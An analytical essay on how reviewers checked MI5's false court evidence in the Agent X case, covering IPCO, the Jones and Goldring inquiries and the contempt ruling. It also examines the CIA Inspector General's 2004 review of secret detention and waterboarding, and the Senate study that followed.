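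The court granted an injunction that prevented the BBC from identifying X, and the BBC broadcast the rest of the story in May 2022. MI5 then used Witness A's evidence against Beth, who had brought a human rights claim in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court that hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. In June 2024, the Tribunal allowed MI5 to keep to its policy and found that MI5 had gone to "extensive lengths" to uphold it. Beth later challenged that ruling in the High Court. People therefore usually say that MI5 misled three courts, although two of them were the High Court in separate cases.

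### Why a missing record proved nothing

MI5 had admitted to the special advocates in February 2022 that it had no notes of the June 2020 discussions. It still said it was "evident" that Officer 2 had kept to the policy, arguing that somebody would have recorded it if he had disclosed X's role, and that the BBC had not said he did.

A missing record is evidence that something did not happen only if somebody would have recorded it. Suppose there was a 50% chance, before anyone looked for a record, that Officer 2 had disclosed X's role. If MI5 officers record 95% of such disclosures, finding no record lowers the chance to about 5%. If the officer recorded none of his calls, the chance stays at 50%. MI5's position was close to the second case, because it had told the special advocates that nobody had written anything down. Carr and colleagues likewise argue that the lack of notes should have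 made MI5 less confident in its answer, but MI5 treated it as a reason for certainty.

X's file contained a document authorising Officer 2 to tell De Simone that X was an agent if he considered it necessary. An officer who has permission to disclose a secret, and who then persuades a journalist to drop the subject, has quite probably used that permission. MI5 could have argued that an officer would record a step as serious as breaking the policy even if he did not write up ordinary calls, but the document suggests otherwise. MI5 described the authorisation to the special advocates as "internal discussions" about an option it had not pursued.

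MI5's argument from the BBC's silence was no better. De Simone had already disputed Witness A's account of the calls. He had not added that Officer 2 had disclosed X's role, and MI5 treated that silence as agreement. But he didn't know that anyone was asking, because the special advocates' questions and MI5's answers were part of the secret proceedings, and he saw none of that exchange until March 2025.

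### Evidence from someone who was not there

Witness A gave a corporate witness statement, in which one person gives evidence on behalf of an organisation. Government departments often use these statements, and one advantage for an intelligence agency is that fewer officers have to appear. In this case, the statement turned one man's claim about his own phone calls into a deputy director's account, backed by 18 years' service, of what "MI5" had done. The claim gained authority as it moved up the organisation, although nobody had added any evidence for it.

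Court rules already required a witness to distinguish what they knew themselves from what others had told them, and to give the source. Carr and colleagues quote an earlier judge, who explained that a corporate entity "cannot experience events", so the witness has to name the person who did. If Witness A had followed the rule, the court would have learned that MI5 had no records of the calls, that its account of them depended entirely on what officers remembered, and when MI5 had asked those officers.

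The judges said that in future cases the person with the most direct knowledge should normally give the evidence. If an agency uses a corporate statement instead, they said, the officers whose memories it relies on should read and confirm the relevant passage, and the witness should report how confident those officers were and whether anyone had tested their recollection. The agency can give the officers' identities in secret if necessary. These steps would show the court when it was relying on one person's memory, and who was responsible if that memory was invented. They would not stop a determined liar, who could simply confirm a false passage.

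### How IPCO reversed a correct finding

IPCO was in a much better position than the special advocates, since it could inspect MI5's files and had no hearing a few days away. Before an inspection, MI5 gives IPCO a complete list of the agents it has authorised in the period, and IPCO selects cases from it. IPCO had never selected X's case before January 2022, when MI5 wrote to it about the BBC's interest (IPCO, 2025). Inspectors did an initial review in May and a detailed inspection in August.

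The inspectors found several breaches of the rules on managing agents, including breaches of MI5's duties towards the safety of X and of people affected by what he did. They also found the document authorising Officer 2 to disclose X's role, and concluded from the records that MI5 had disclosed that role to the BBC. After the court allowed the BBC to publish the inspection report, the Centre for Women's Justice, whose lawyers represent Beth, described the report in *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings’ by MI5 to manage the risks*.

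In February 2023, IPCO sent MI5 a draft of the report that included that finding. IPCO normally lets an inspected body check a draft for factual errors, which is sensible because inspectors do get details wrong. MI5 responded by denying the finding. In April, IPCO officials asked for contemporaneous documents to support the denial and received none.

Sir Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and head of IPCO, took this up himself in December 2023. BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* quotes his letter telling MI5 that IPCO was entitled to infer "on the balance of probabilities" that MI5 had disclosed X's role. He noted that MI5 had neither produced documents nor explained how else it had persuaded De Simone to drop the story. Either MI5 had kept poor records or it had not shown its records to the inspectors, and he regarded both possibilities as serious.

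MI5 replied with "firm assurances" that it had followed the policy. It still had no records from the time, so it sent copies of the evidence it had prepared for the injunction case. IPCO then removed its finding, and in March 2024 Leveson sent MI5's Director General a final report that accepted the assurances.

IPCO said it made the change because of MI5's assertions, MI5's evidence to the High Court, and the absence of any assertion in De Simone's statement that MI5 had disclosed X's role. The first two had the same origin, because the court evidence repeated what Officer 2 had told his colleagues. MI5 had not taken more care over its evidence to the court than over a letter, though IPCO could reasonably assume that it had. The judge who received the evidence had no independent means of checking it either.

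IPCO misread De Simone's statement and counted it in MI5's favour. He had not mentioned a disclosure, but he had written that Witness A's account of the calls was wrong in various respects, and the main point of that account was that no disclosure had taken place. His statement therefore gave IPCO a reason to question MI5's evidence.

Secrecy also kept the two sets of reviewers from helping each other. While IPCO believed that MI5 had broken its policy, MI5 took no active step to tell the High Court. The special advocates had come to suspect the same from documents in the court case, but both they and IPCO met firm denials. Carr and colleagues conclude that neither could take the matter further, and that every independent check on MI5 depends on MI5's candour.

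This is a little generous to IPCO. De Simone was the only person outside MI5 who knew what Officer 2 had told him, and IPCO's published chronology does not mention any approach to him. Asking him directly whether MI5 had confirmed X's role might have given something away, but an open question about what Officer 2 had said would have revealed much less, since De Simone had already told the court that he disputed MI5's account. He might have refused to discuss it, as journalists often do. IPCO could also have kept its finding and printed MI5's denial beside it. Leveson had already described the finding as an inference from the records, and MI5 had produced no new ones.

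IPCO says the point was not material to its inspection, because MI5 should have had a clear record of the decision, whatever it was, and did not. IPCO strengthened its criticism of MI5's record-keeping in the final report. This fairly describes IPCO's own job, but the reversed finding also concerned other people. Beth's claim was before the Tribunal at the time, and three months after IPCO's report the Tribunal ruled against her on the policy that MI5 had broken.

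### Two inquiries that cleared MI5

De Simone wrote to MI5 in November 2024 to say that the BBC planned to report the disclosure. Government lawyers answered that MI5 stood by "the entirety" of its account and invited him to produce evidence. On 13 December MI5's lawyers went to the BBC and listened to a recording of one of the calls. Five days later they told the High Court that part of MI5's evidence might be incorrect, and in January 2025 MI5 apologised.

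Two inquiries followed. MI5 ran an internal disciplinary investigation, whose investigators spent many hours interviewing staff. The Home Secretary and MI5's Director General also appointed an outside lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, to review the matter and report to them. In April 2025 MI5 told the court that both inquiries had found no deliberate attempt to mislead it. The internal investigators did find that Officer 2 and a colleague, Officer 3, had failed to act with reasonable care and competence. Jones blamed the lack of a written record, which had left Officer 2 to reconstruct the calls from memory many months later.

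Jones had reasons for thinking nobody had lied. MI5 had already decided to let Officer 2 disclose X's role, so admitting the disclosure would only have shown that Officer 2 had carried out that decision. Jones also thought MI5 must have realised that De Simone knew what he and Officer 2 had said to each other and might have recorded it, so lying would have been foolish. He found that MI5 staff took the accuracy of court evidence seriously. MI5's Director General Strategy, "Witness B", told the court that he agreed with Jones and could see no advantage to MI5 in giving false evidence.

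These arguments about what a sensible officer would have done are much weaker than evidence of what Officer 2 remembered, and MI5 had some of that evidence. The BBC's *How MI5 piled falsehood on falsehood in the case of neo-Nazi spy* reports that Jones called Officer 2's recollection "uncertain", but that the note of an internal meeting shows Officer 2 giving a detailed account of the call. Officer 2 insisted that he had kept to the policy and described De Simone's "long pauses". MI5 had arranged the meeting to decide what to tell the court and the special advocates. People can have detailed false memories, but such an account is hard to reconcile with an officer doing his best to piece together a call he barely remembered.

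### What the High Court found wrong with them

In July 2025 Carr and colleagues ruled that they could not rely on either inquiry. They identified three major defects in how the investigators had worked. They did not find that anyone had lied, because they had not heard from the officers.

The investigators had never spoken to De Simone. To find out whether Officer 2 had lied about the calls, they needed to know what he had said in them. MI5 had no record and Officer 2 said he could not recall, so the obvious step was to ask De Simone, who had been on the other end. The BBC's barrister had told the court on 2 May 2025 that he expected MI5 to do so. MI5 said both inquiries had assumed that the BBC had already handed over everything relevant, but in May De Simone produced further notes, recordings and messages. These showed how long the calls were, that a second MI5 officer had joined one of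 them, and that other people's roles had come up. They included texts from October 2021, three months before Witness A signed the false statement, which in De Simone's view showed that Officer 2 still remembered the conversations clearly.

The judges found Jones's terms of reference incoherent. He was to establish what had happened, but not to "make findings about why specific individuals did or did not do certain things". A limit like this can make sense when a separate disciplinary process will deal with individuals, but here it excluded the question the court most needed answered, which was whether somebody gave false evidence by mistake or on purpose. The recommendations also depend on the answer. If an officer forgot a conversation, better note-taking might solve the problem, but a dishonest officer can leave the disclosure out of the notes.

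Jones nevertheless reported that there had been no deliberate attempt to mislead the court, and he first did so without having spoken to Officer 2. A reader of his report would have taken this as the verdict of an independent outsider, but MI5's own investigators had done the questioning of Officer 2 about his honesty. An external reviewer given terms like these should either have the restriction removed or state plainly that the question of motive remains open.

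The third defect was that both inquiries had already reached conclusions when they reconsidered the case. When De Simone's new material arrived, the internal investigators interviewed Officer 2 again and still found him credible. Carr and colleagues accept that the investigators acted in good faith, but think that people who have already decided a witness is honest will struggle to start afresh. There were also signs that the investigators had grown close to the witnesses. One thanked interviewees for their "time and honesty" before establishing whether they had been honest.

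The new material might also have given Officer 2 a motive to lie, because it showed that the disclosures went well beyond X. Jones considered this in a supplementary report in late May. He noted that his terms prevented findings on motive, and relied on the internal investigators' view that Officer 2 had been open and honest. He added that even if Officer 2 had lied, there was no evidence that others had joined in. The judges found this conclusion substantially less confident than his first. The external review now depended on the internal one for its view of Officer 2's honesty, and because both had the same witnesses, it added little to the internal review.

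MI5's account to the special advocates in February 2022 did not match what Witness A and Officer 2 were now saying. MI5 already held the information that showed this further discrepancy, but neither inquiry seems to have looked into it.

### The open report

Jones wrote a secret report and an "open" version for the public. He and Witness B assured the court that the open version was a fair and accurate account. When the special advocates asked to see the secret report, the Attorney General relied on those assurances to oppose them. MI5 agreed to disclose it only after the judge indicated that he would probably order it to.

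The judges then compared the two versions and disagreed with the assurances. Jones had left several critical matters out of the open report, including IPCO's entire investigation of the same question, in which its Commissioner had at one stage concluded that MI5 broke its policy. The secret version also contained considerable detail about what officers other than Officer 2 had known.

These omissions all made the open report's explanation more convincing. A bad memory explains most of what happened if Officer 2 was the only person who knew about it and nobody challenged MI5 until November 2024. That explanation is much harder to believe when the reader knows that a watchdog disputed MI5's account in February 2023 and again that December. An intelligence agency has to remove secrets from a report before publishing it, but the existence of IPCO's inspection was evidently not too secret to release,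 since the court later had it disclosed. Somebody who does not answer to the agency has to read both versions to judge whether the public one is fair.

Until shortly before the hearing in June 2025, MI5 still refused to confirm or deny that X was an agent, even though it had by then accepted that the recording was genuine and that Witness A's evidence was wrong. The judges called this refusal "patently unrealistic" and pointed out that it cast formal doubt on De Simone's honesty when MI5 knew he had told the truth.

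### Goldring's investigation

Carr and colleagues asked for a new investigation under IPCO. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal held its own hearing eight days later. On 30 July, it also turned to IPCO, in a unanimous judgment by Singh (2025) in *Beth v Security Service*. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2025) wrote to Leveson to ask how false evidence had come before it, because it needed to know this before deciding whether anyone had committed contempt of court. Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence* explains that the false evidence had disadvantaged Beth by leading the Tribunal to wrongly allow MI5 to present its defence in secret. MI5 had also failed to disclose several relevant internal policies.

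*Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (Starmer, 2025) announced the new investigation to Parliament in September. IPCO's *Agent X Investigation* records that the Prime Minister ordered it under section 239 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 and that IPCO's deputy commissioner, Sir John Goldring, led it. Unlike Jones, Goldring had statutory powers. He was to report to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary, the High Court and the Tribunal. According to IPCO, MI5's Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, also assured Leveson that the investigators could see confidential legal advice where they needed it. This was another assurance from the organisation under review, but investigators would notice at once if MI5 broke it.

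Goldring's team collected far more evidence than its predecessors. In IPCO's *Agent X Progress update to The Rt. Hon. Lord Hermer KC* (December 2025), Leveson told the Attorney General that the team had reviewed "a great many documents" that neither the High Court nor the Tribunal had received. The team had also appealed to all MI5 staff for information. Leveson was surprised that new material was still emerging almost a year after MI5 admitted its evidence was false.

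Goldring's findings, which Leveson published on 16 July 2026, contradict the earlier inquiries on the main point. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises them. Officer 2 "knew throughout what he had done" and did not report it. Other people in MI5 knew the agency had broken its policy but allowed a false account to persist. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry, and staff missed several opportunities to correct the record. When IPCO challenged MI5 a second time, MI5 relied on answers it had already given to the court and the special advocates, without checking them.

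Goldring found that Officer 2 had lied to his colleagues. LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* quotes his conclusion that "his lies formed the foundation of MI5's false account". The law firm Irwin Mitchell's *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026) reports that Goldring also found a second senior officer had kept the false account going by misrepresenting what he had been told. Enikos identifies this officer as Officer 3. The internal investigators had criticised the same two men only for a lack of care and competence.

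Goldring also found that MI5 officers had breached their duty of candour, which requires public bodies to give a court full and accurate information. MI5's lawyers had not explained the duty to the people whose accounts went into witness statements, because they assumed everyone already understood it. This kind of failure can happen without anyone lying, because an officer who answers a colleague's question in a meeting may not realise that the answer will reach a judge as evidence.

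The High Court judges wrote that MI5 had authorised Officer 2 to disclose X's role, and IPCO's inspectors had found a document to that effect, but Goldring found that nobody had obtained "proper authorisation". Both could be true if somebody approved the disclosure without following the right procedure. If so, this removes the main support for Jones's view that Officer 2 had nothing to gain by lying, which was that Officer 2 would merely have been admitting to an authorised act. An officer who had disclosed X's role without proper approval, and had also discussed other people, would have had a lot to hide.

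MI5 no longer argues that it was all a mistake. At a High Court hearing in September 2026, its barrister, Tim Otty, said it accepted Goldring's findings "without reservation", Enikos reports. This admission carries more weight than MI5's earlier denials, but it does not settle the case against each officer, because individual officers may still dispute findings that MI5 accepts.

### Whether IPCO should have investigated

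MI5 had misled IPCO, but IPCO had also made a mistake of its own when it dropped a correct finding, partly because it had misread a witness statement. A complete account of how the false evidence survived until 2024 has to cover that mistake, yet Leveson, who was responsible for the investigation, had signed off the report containing it. The investigation team was also close to the original inspection. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* states that the team included an IPCO inspector and that IPCO managers and lawyers assisted it.

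Leveson's office had also taken a public position on the reversal before the investigation started. On the day of the High Court's judgment, it issued the statement explaining that the disclosure was not material to its inspection and that it had relied on MI5's evidence. The judges had just criticised MI5's investigators for reappraising their own earlier conclusions, and IPCO was in a similar position regarding its own conduct.

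There were still good reasons to choose IPCO. Its staff had the necessary clearances, knew how MI5 handles agents, and had the legal power to demand documents. Its inspectors had also been right about the disclosure in 2022, when MI5's lawyers and managers were wrong. Any bias it had was likely to be against MI5, which was a useful change after two inquiries that MI5 had commissioned or helped to commission. The High Court knew that IPCO had reversed its finding and still considered it the most appropriate body.

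How much the conflict of interest matters therefore depends on which finding a reader wants to rely on. The findings about MI5 are supported by documents, a recording and MI5's own confession. But the core findings in IPCO's announcement concern only MI5's conduct. In his accompanying statement, Leveson said that MI5 had misled IPCO, but he did not discuss whether IPCO should have resisted. It would have been fairly easy to give that question to somebody else, such as a retired judge with a security clearance and no connection to IPCO, and leave the rest to Goldring.

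### Reforms and the contempt ruling

McCallum has started what IPCO calls a major programme of work to correct the failings, and IPCO will monitor it. MI5 had already changed its rules for handling agents after the 2022 inspection, and inspectors have since tested those changes. Jones had recommended reviewing MI5's guidance on NCND, corporate witness statements and dealing with the media. MI5 also apologised to Beth and paid her compensation to settle her claim, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts*, and the government plans to tighten oversight of the agency.

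New rules on record-keeping will not achieve much on their own. MI5 already required its staff to write up every contact with a journalist, but Officer 2 filed no write-up, and MI5 then told the court that no such policy existed. The reforms will also have to ensure that somebody checks whether officers follow the rules. IPCO can do some of this checking by asking for the write-ups during inspections and treating a missing one as a reason to interview the officer directly.

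The courts could also have punished those responsible. Knowingly giving a court a false statement can be contempt, punishable by up to two years in prison. At the September hearing, Beth's barrister, Charlotte Kilroy, argued for proceedings against individual officers and against McCallum as head of MI5. She told the judges that the dishonesty was "sustained and long-lasting" and was not the work of one person, and that MI5 had admitted it only when faced with proof. Otty replied that proceedings were neither necessary nor appropriate, and that Officer 2 had already lost his reputation among his colleagues.

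On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided against contempt proceedings. Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026) quotes its conclusion that they "would not be in the public interest", whether against officers, the Director General or MI5 itself. ABC Color's *La Justicia británica exime al MI5 de un proceso de desacato* (2026) reports that one reason was the complexity of such proceedings. According to the legal commentator David Allen Green, other reasons included that a fine would divert money from fighting terrorism, that the court was not well placed to test the evidence, and that MI5 appears to have no separate legal identity that a court could hold in contempt.

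Green, in *Spies and judges*, finds most of this unconvincing. He points out that courts fine water companies even though the money could have been spent on preventing pollution, and that testing evidence is a court's job. He accepts one difficulty. Some of Goldring's findings are disputed, and a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's conclusions, so the judges would have had to establish the facts again. Even an investigation good enough to correct the public record can leave a case against an individual to be proved from the beginning.

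Cyprus Mail reports that the judges left the police free to pass the case to prosecutors if they believe the evidence would support a criminal charge, such as perverting the course of justice. Green doubts that this will lead to charges, because prosecutors must also decide whether a case is in the public interest, and the High Court has said that contempt proceedings were not.

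## The CIA Inspector General's review of secret detention and interrogation

The CIA's Inspector General works inside the agency, but in 2003 his staff obtained better evidence about a covert programme than several of the outside reviewers of Microsoft and MI5 did. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons abroad and interrogated them using methods that included waterboarding, which is pouring water over a cloth on a prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning. The Inspector General's staff watched the interrogators' videotapes and counted how often waterboarding occurred. To judge whether the interrogations had produced useful intelligence, the staff relied much more on what officers told them, and their report contains at least one clear error on that subject.

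### The Inspector General's legal position

Until 1989 the Director of the CIA chose the Inspector General. Congress changed this after the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. The President now nominates the Inspector General, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Only the President can remove the Inspector General, and he must give the intelligence committees of Congress his reasons in writing. Since 2010 he has had to do so at least 30 days before the removal. Twice a year, the Inspector General reports to the Director, who must pass the report to the committees within 30 days. An Inspector General who cannot get significant documents for an investigation must tell the committees immediately.

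This gives the Inspector General a more independent position than most internal auditors have. But he works under the Director's general supervision. The Director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the committees. In 2003 the Inspector General was John Helgerson, who had spent most of his career at the CIA and had once run its analysis branch.

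### What prompted the review and what the staff examined

Helgerson could not use these powers to review the programme until someone told him it existed. The CIA captured its first important prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, in March 2002 and began using harsher techniques on him in August. According to the CIA Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004), the head of clandestine operations told the Inspector General's office about the programme in November 2002. That month, a prisoner named Gul Rahman died in CIA custody. In January 2003 the head of clandestine operations passed on allegations that staff had used unauthorised techniques on another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, and asked for an investigation. Other employees separately told the office they were worried about human rights violations. Helgerson then opened a review of the whole programme,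 covering September 2001 to mid-October 2003.

The CIA Inspector General's appendix *Procedures and Resources* describes the work. A team of twelve, led by Helgerson's deputy, conducted over 100 interviews, some with the Director and other senior managers. The team visited interrogation sites and received over 38,000 pages of documents from CIA offices. The review left out renditions (transfers of prisoners between countries outside the normal legal process) and interrogations the CIA conducted jointly with the US military. The CIA Inspector General (2004) told a White House oversight board that the review also left out the deaths of two detainees in Iraq.

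The 38,000 pages were only partly direct evidence, because the offices under review had done the searching. The team had asked for everything about the treatment of detainees, but it would not have received a file that those offices overlooked or held back. It had stronger evidence about the site where the CIA had held Abu Zubaydah, because it could compare three kinds of record from the time: videotapes, logs and the cables that the site sent to headquarters.

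The CIA Inspector General found that 11 of the 92 interrogation tapes were blank, two more were blank except for a minute or two, and two were broken. Twelve of the 92 showed the harsher techniques. By checking the tapes against the logs and cables, the team also found a 21-hour gap in the recordings that included two waterboarding sessions. The team could learn of those sessions only from the written records, but it needed the tapes to see how the interrogators poured the water.

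### Two checks of the same tapes

The Justice Department had approved the techniques in a secret legal opinion of 1 August 2002, which concluded that using them on Abu Zubaydah would not break the US law against torture. The department's lawyers had not seen any interrogations and relied on the CIA for the facts. They wrote that their advice was limited to those facts and might not apply if the facts changed. The programme's legality therefore depended partly on the CIA's own account.

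A lawyer from the CIA's Office of General Counsel watched the tapes in November and December 2002 to check them against the opinion and the written record, and reported no deviation from either. In May 2003 Helgerson's staff reviewed the same tapes and found that the interrogators had used the waterboard differently from what the opinion described. The team later found the same problem in the waterboarding of a second prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the September 11 attacks.

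| Aspect of waterboarding | What the CIA had told the Justice Department | What the Inspector General's staff found |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | It would "not be substantial" | At least 83 applications to Abu Zubaydah and at least 183 to Mohammed |
| Amount of water | The interrogator would pour it in a controlled way, usually from a cup or small watering can | Interrogators continuously poured large volumes |
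| Length of each application | 20 to 40 seconds | Mostly under 10 seconds for Abu Zubaydah |

Not all the differences made the technique harsher, since most applications to Abu Zubaydah were shorter than the opinion allowed. But one of the interrogators acknowledged that the CIA's method differed from the one used in SERE, the military training on which the opinion drew, and explained that the CIA's version was "for real". SERE teaches US service members to resist interrogation.

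The lawyer may have noticed the differences and thought them legally unimportant. The Attorney General took a similar view in July 2003, when he told the CIA that its conduct was still within the scope of the opinion. But the lawyer's task was to look for deviations, and he reported none. He had the direct evidence, but his position was not independent because he worked for the office that had obtained the opinion and advised the interrogators. A finding that the interrogators had gone beyond the opinion would have been awkward for his colleagues.

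The Attorney General's approval had the same weakness as the original opinion. The CIA had told him that interrogators had used the waterboard 119 times on one person, but the CIA Inspector General concluded that they had used it at least 183 times on one prisoner. The CIA blacked out the prisoner's name when it released the report, but it must be Mohammed, since interrogators waterboarded only three people and the figures for the other two are much lower. The Attorney General therefore seems to have approved the repetition based on a figure that was about a third too low. Some of the difference may come from the counting method, because Helgerson's staff counted every separate pouring of water, however brief.

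The figure for Mohammed is also less certain than the one for Abu Zubaydah. The site with the tapes had closed before the CIA captured him, so the count presumably came from the interrogators' written records. The interrogators had little reason to exaggerate, so "at least 183" is more believable as a minimum than as an exact total.

Helgerson also reported complaints from the CIA's medical office, which said nobody had consulted it when the CIA first assessed the risks. The office thought the CIA had probably misrepresented the expertise of the psychologists who ran the interrogations, and that SERE experience with the waterboard was "almost irrelevant" to how the psychologists used it. The office's staff had monitored the interrogations and might have wanted to distance themselves from them, but the tapes support their claim that the waterboard was used differently than in SERE.

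Medical staff commented on a draft of the report in January 2004, according to a CIA (2004) memo. Helgerson kept his finding about the waterboard in the final version, whereas IPCO dropped its correct finding about MI5 after MI5 objected to a draft. Helgerson's staff had seen the conduct on tape, so a denial from the interrogators would not have been very convincing.

### Conduct that nobody had recorded

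Two allegations about threats show the value of the tapes. On one tape, an interrogator threatened to cut the throat of Abu Zubaydah's mother if a child died in America and Abu Zubaydah had known something about it, so the CIA Inspector General could report the threat as fact. In the other case, a witness said that a CIA officer had threatened to bring in al-Nashiri's mother, and the officer denied it. The Inspector General's team had no recording of that session and could only report both accounts.

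The CIA Inspector General also reached no authoritative finding on several other allegations about al-Nashiri's treatment, calling the facts "disputed or too ambiguous." Witnesses described stress positions that could have injured him, the use of a stiff brush, and an officer standing on his shackles. One interrogator admitted that he and a colleague had smoked cigars and blown smoke in al-Nashiri's face, but claimed they did it to cover the stench in the room and to stay alert late at night. The report might have been equally inconclusive about waterboarding if all the evidence on it had been of this kind.

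Interviews produced firm findings in some cases where people admitted what they had done. An officer had brought an unloaded handgun and a power drill into al-Nashiri's cell to frighten him. Neither the officer nor the colleague who agreed to it told headquarters, but officers who arrived later on temporary duty heard about it and reported it. The team sent its findings to the Justice Department, which declined to prosecute in September 2003. At another site, staff admitted to staging mock executions. In one, a guard dressed as a prisoner lay on the ground as if he had been shot.

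The report describes the sites that held the most important prisoners as well documented and mostly compliant, but it is much more critical of how the CIA ran detention elsewhere in the early months. The findings are hard to compare because reviewers can find fewer deviations at a site that keeps few records. Helgerson's staff learned about improvised methods at the other sites largely because colleagues told them.

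### Whether the interrogations produced useful intelligence

Helgerson's staff had "no doubt" that the programme had been effective overall, because detained terrorists could not carry out attacks and interrogating them had helped the CIA find others. They were more cautious about the harsh techniques, calling their effect a more subjective question on which data was limited. They found no evidence that any of the plots detainees described were imminent.

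Some of the evidence for the programme's effectiveness was a count of the CIA's own output, more than 3,000 intelligence reports from detainees by the end of April 2003. This count does not show how many of the reports were true or useful, or whether the CIA could have learned the same things by ordinary questioning. On those questions, the Inspector General's review relies heavily on opinion. The Director said the techniques had been extremely valuable, and senior managers believed the programme had saved lives. They may have been right, but they were judging a programme they had ordered or run.

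How headquarters judged prisoners made these opinions even harder to test. Officers told the CIA Inspector General's staff that the agency had known little about al-Qaeda, and that analysts therefore guessed what a prisoner ought to know. If he did not answer, headquarters assumed he was holding back and recommended more harsh techniques. Abu Zubaydah's interrogators thought he was already cooperating and wanted to stop, but headquarters disagreed. The interrogators waterboarded him once more while officers sent to assess him watched, and those officers then reported that he no longer needed the techniques. Under this reasoning, silence meant that a prisoner needed harsher treatment and new information meant that the treatment had worked, so a prisoner with nothing more to tell could not prove it.

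Helgerson's staff made their own comparison and found that Abu Zubaydah had contributed to more intelligence reports between the end of his waterboarding and 30 April 2003 than before the harsh techniques began. But they declined to credit the waterboard, because the length of his detention might have been the cause. Their caution was justified, since the later period lasted about eight months, roughly twice as long as the earlier one. According to PBS, the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff later found that his first two months of interrogation, before the techniques, had produced more reports than the two-month phase that included them. Neither count measures the value of what he said, and the CIA could answer that the techniques were supposed to make him talk afterwards, so counting reports from the period when they were in use is not a fair test.

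The 2004 report credits Mohammed with information that helped lead to the arrest of several people, including Saleh al-Marri, whom it describes as a sleeper operative in New York. The claim about al-Marri is wrong, because US authorities arrested him in December 2001 and the CIA did not have Mohammed in custody until March 2003. Helgerson's staff had compared tapes with cables closely enough to find a 21-hour gap, but they don't seem to have made the simple check of comparing this claim with the date of the arrest.

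Helgerson recommended a further study of each technique by a group that included independent experts from outside the CIA. The CIA's *Response to Request from Director for Assessment of EIT Effectiveness* (2005) contains two assessments written after that recommendation. One reviewer wrote that secrecy rules had restricted the inquiry to material from the office that ran the programme, although that office had supplied everything requested, and concluded that there was no objective way to measure whether the techniques worked. The other agreed with CIA officers that the programme was a great success, but acknowledged lacking the right background and expertise for the task and said the review had been "heavily reliant" on the willingness of counterterrorism staff to provide facts. The reviewers came from outside the CIA, as Helgerson had recommended, but their evidence on effectiveness was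 less independent than that of his own staff.

### The Senate study and the replies to it

On 9 November 2005 the CIA destroyed the tapes that its Inspector General's staff had watched. In March 2009 a Senate investigation into the destruction led the Senate Intelligence Committee (2014) to begin a much larger study of the whole programme. The full study is more than 6,700 pages long and remains secret, but the committee published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014.

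One of the study's twenty conclusions is that the CIA impeded oversight by its own Inspector General. The committee found that the CIA did not brief his office on the programme until after a detainee died. During the reviews that followed, CIA personnel gave the office inaccurate information about how they ran the programme and how effective the techniques were. Some of this information went into the 2004 report and remained uncorrected. The committee also found that Porter Goss, then Director, asked Helgerson in writing in 2005 not to start further reviews of the programme until he had finished those under way.

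This criticism weakens the 2004 report's account of effectiveness much more than its findings about the waterboard. If officers misinformed Helgerson's staff about which arrests a prisoner's information had led to, the report could have repeated the error. But a false description of how they had poured the water would have conflicted with the tapes.

In its reply, the CIA (2013) denied that it had resisted internal or external oversight. It accepted that officers had made a limited number of inaccurate statements about the programme. It also admitted that it had never carried out a comprehensive and independent analysis of the techniques' effectiveness, and that it had let contractors who helped design the techniques also assess how well they worked. It took no position on whether it could have obtained the same intelligence by other means, calling the answer "unknowable". The officers whom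 Helgerson's staff had interviewed were much more confident.

In its reply, the CIA also says that it had made numerous referrals to the Inspector General about the treatment of detainees. That is a fair point, because the 2003 review began partly with such a referral. But the referrals do not rebut the committee's finding, because an agency can report some abuses promptly and still give its reviewer inaccurate information about others.

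The CIA's main complaint about method was that the Senate staff relied on documents and interviewed no participants, because a criminal investigation was under way. The staff did use records of interviews the Inspector General's office had conducted years earlier, but they could not ask anyone to explain apparent contradictions. The objection matters most when judging whether somebody meant to mislead, since an officer might have had an innocent explanation, and much less when judging whether a statement was true, since interviews could not change facts such as the date of al-Marri's arrest.

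Six Republican committee members dissented, and Document Afterlives lists them as Saxby Chambliss, Richard Burr, James Risch, Dan Coats, Marco Rubio and Tom Coburn. Republicans had already filed comments in February 2013 opposing the study and its conclusions, according to FAS's *A Look Back at Congressional Oversight of Intelligence, 2011-2012*. They too objected to the lack of interviews, and they rejected the majority's conclusion that the techniques had not been effective for obtaining intelligence. The law would have required Helgerson to tell Congress if the CIA had refused him significant documents, which offers some support for the view that the agency did not obstruct him. However, that duty only helps when the Inspector General notices that documents are missing, and it does not protect against interviewees who give wrong answers they believe.

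### Hayden's inquiry into the Inspector General

Helgerson's office continued to investigate the treatment of detainees after 2004, and some CIA officers resented it. In 2007 the Director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the office and put one of his own advisers, the lawyer Robert Deitz, in charge. Hayden was responding to complaints that Helgerson's investigators were slow and unfair to officers. The CIA's reply to the Senate attributes the tension to the number of investigations, worries about their effect on the agency's work, and staff doubts about the office's objectivity.

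Some of these complaints may have been justified. An officer can lose years of his career to an investigation that ends without a finding, and a reviewer with strong legal protection can still be careless or biased. Critics objected mainly to the Director's role in the inquiry. Frederick Hitz, the CIA's Inspector General in the 1990s, pointed out that the law lets the Inspector General investigate the Director, so the Director should not be investigating the Inspector General. Even if Deitz was fair, Helgerson's staff knew while they worked on open cases that the head of the agency was collecting complaints about them. Any of them who hoped to work elsewhere in the CIA later had a reason to be less critical.

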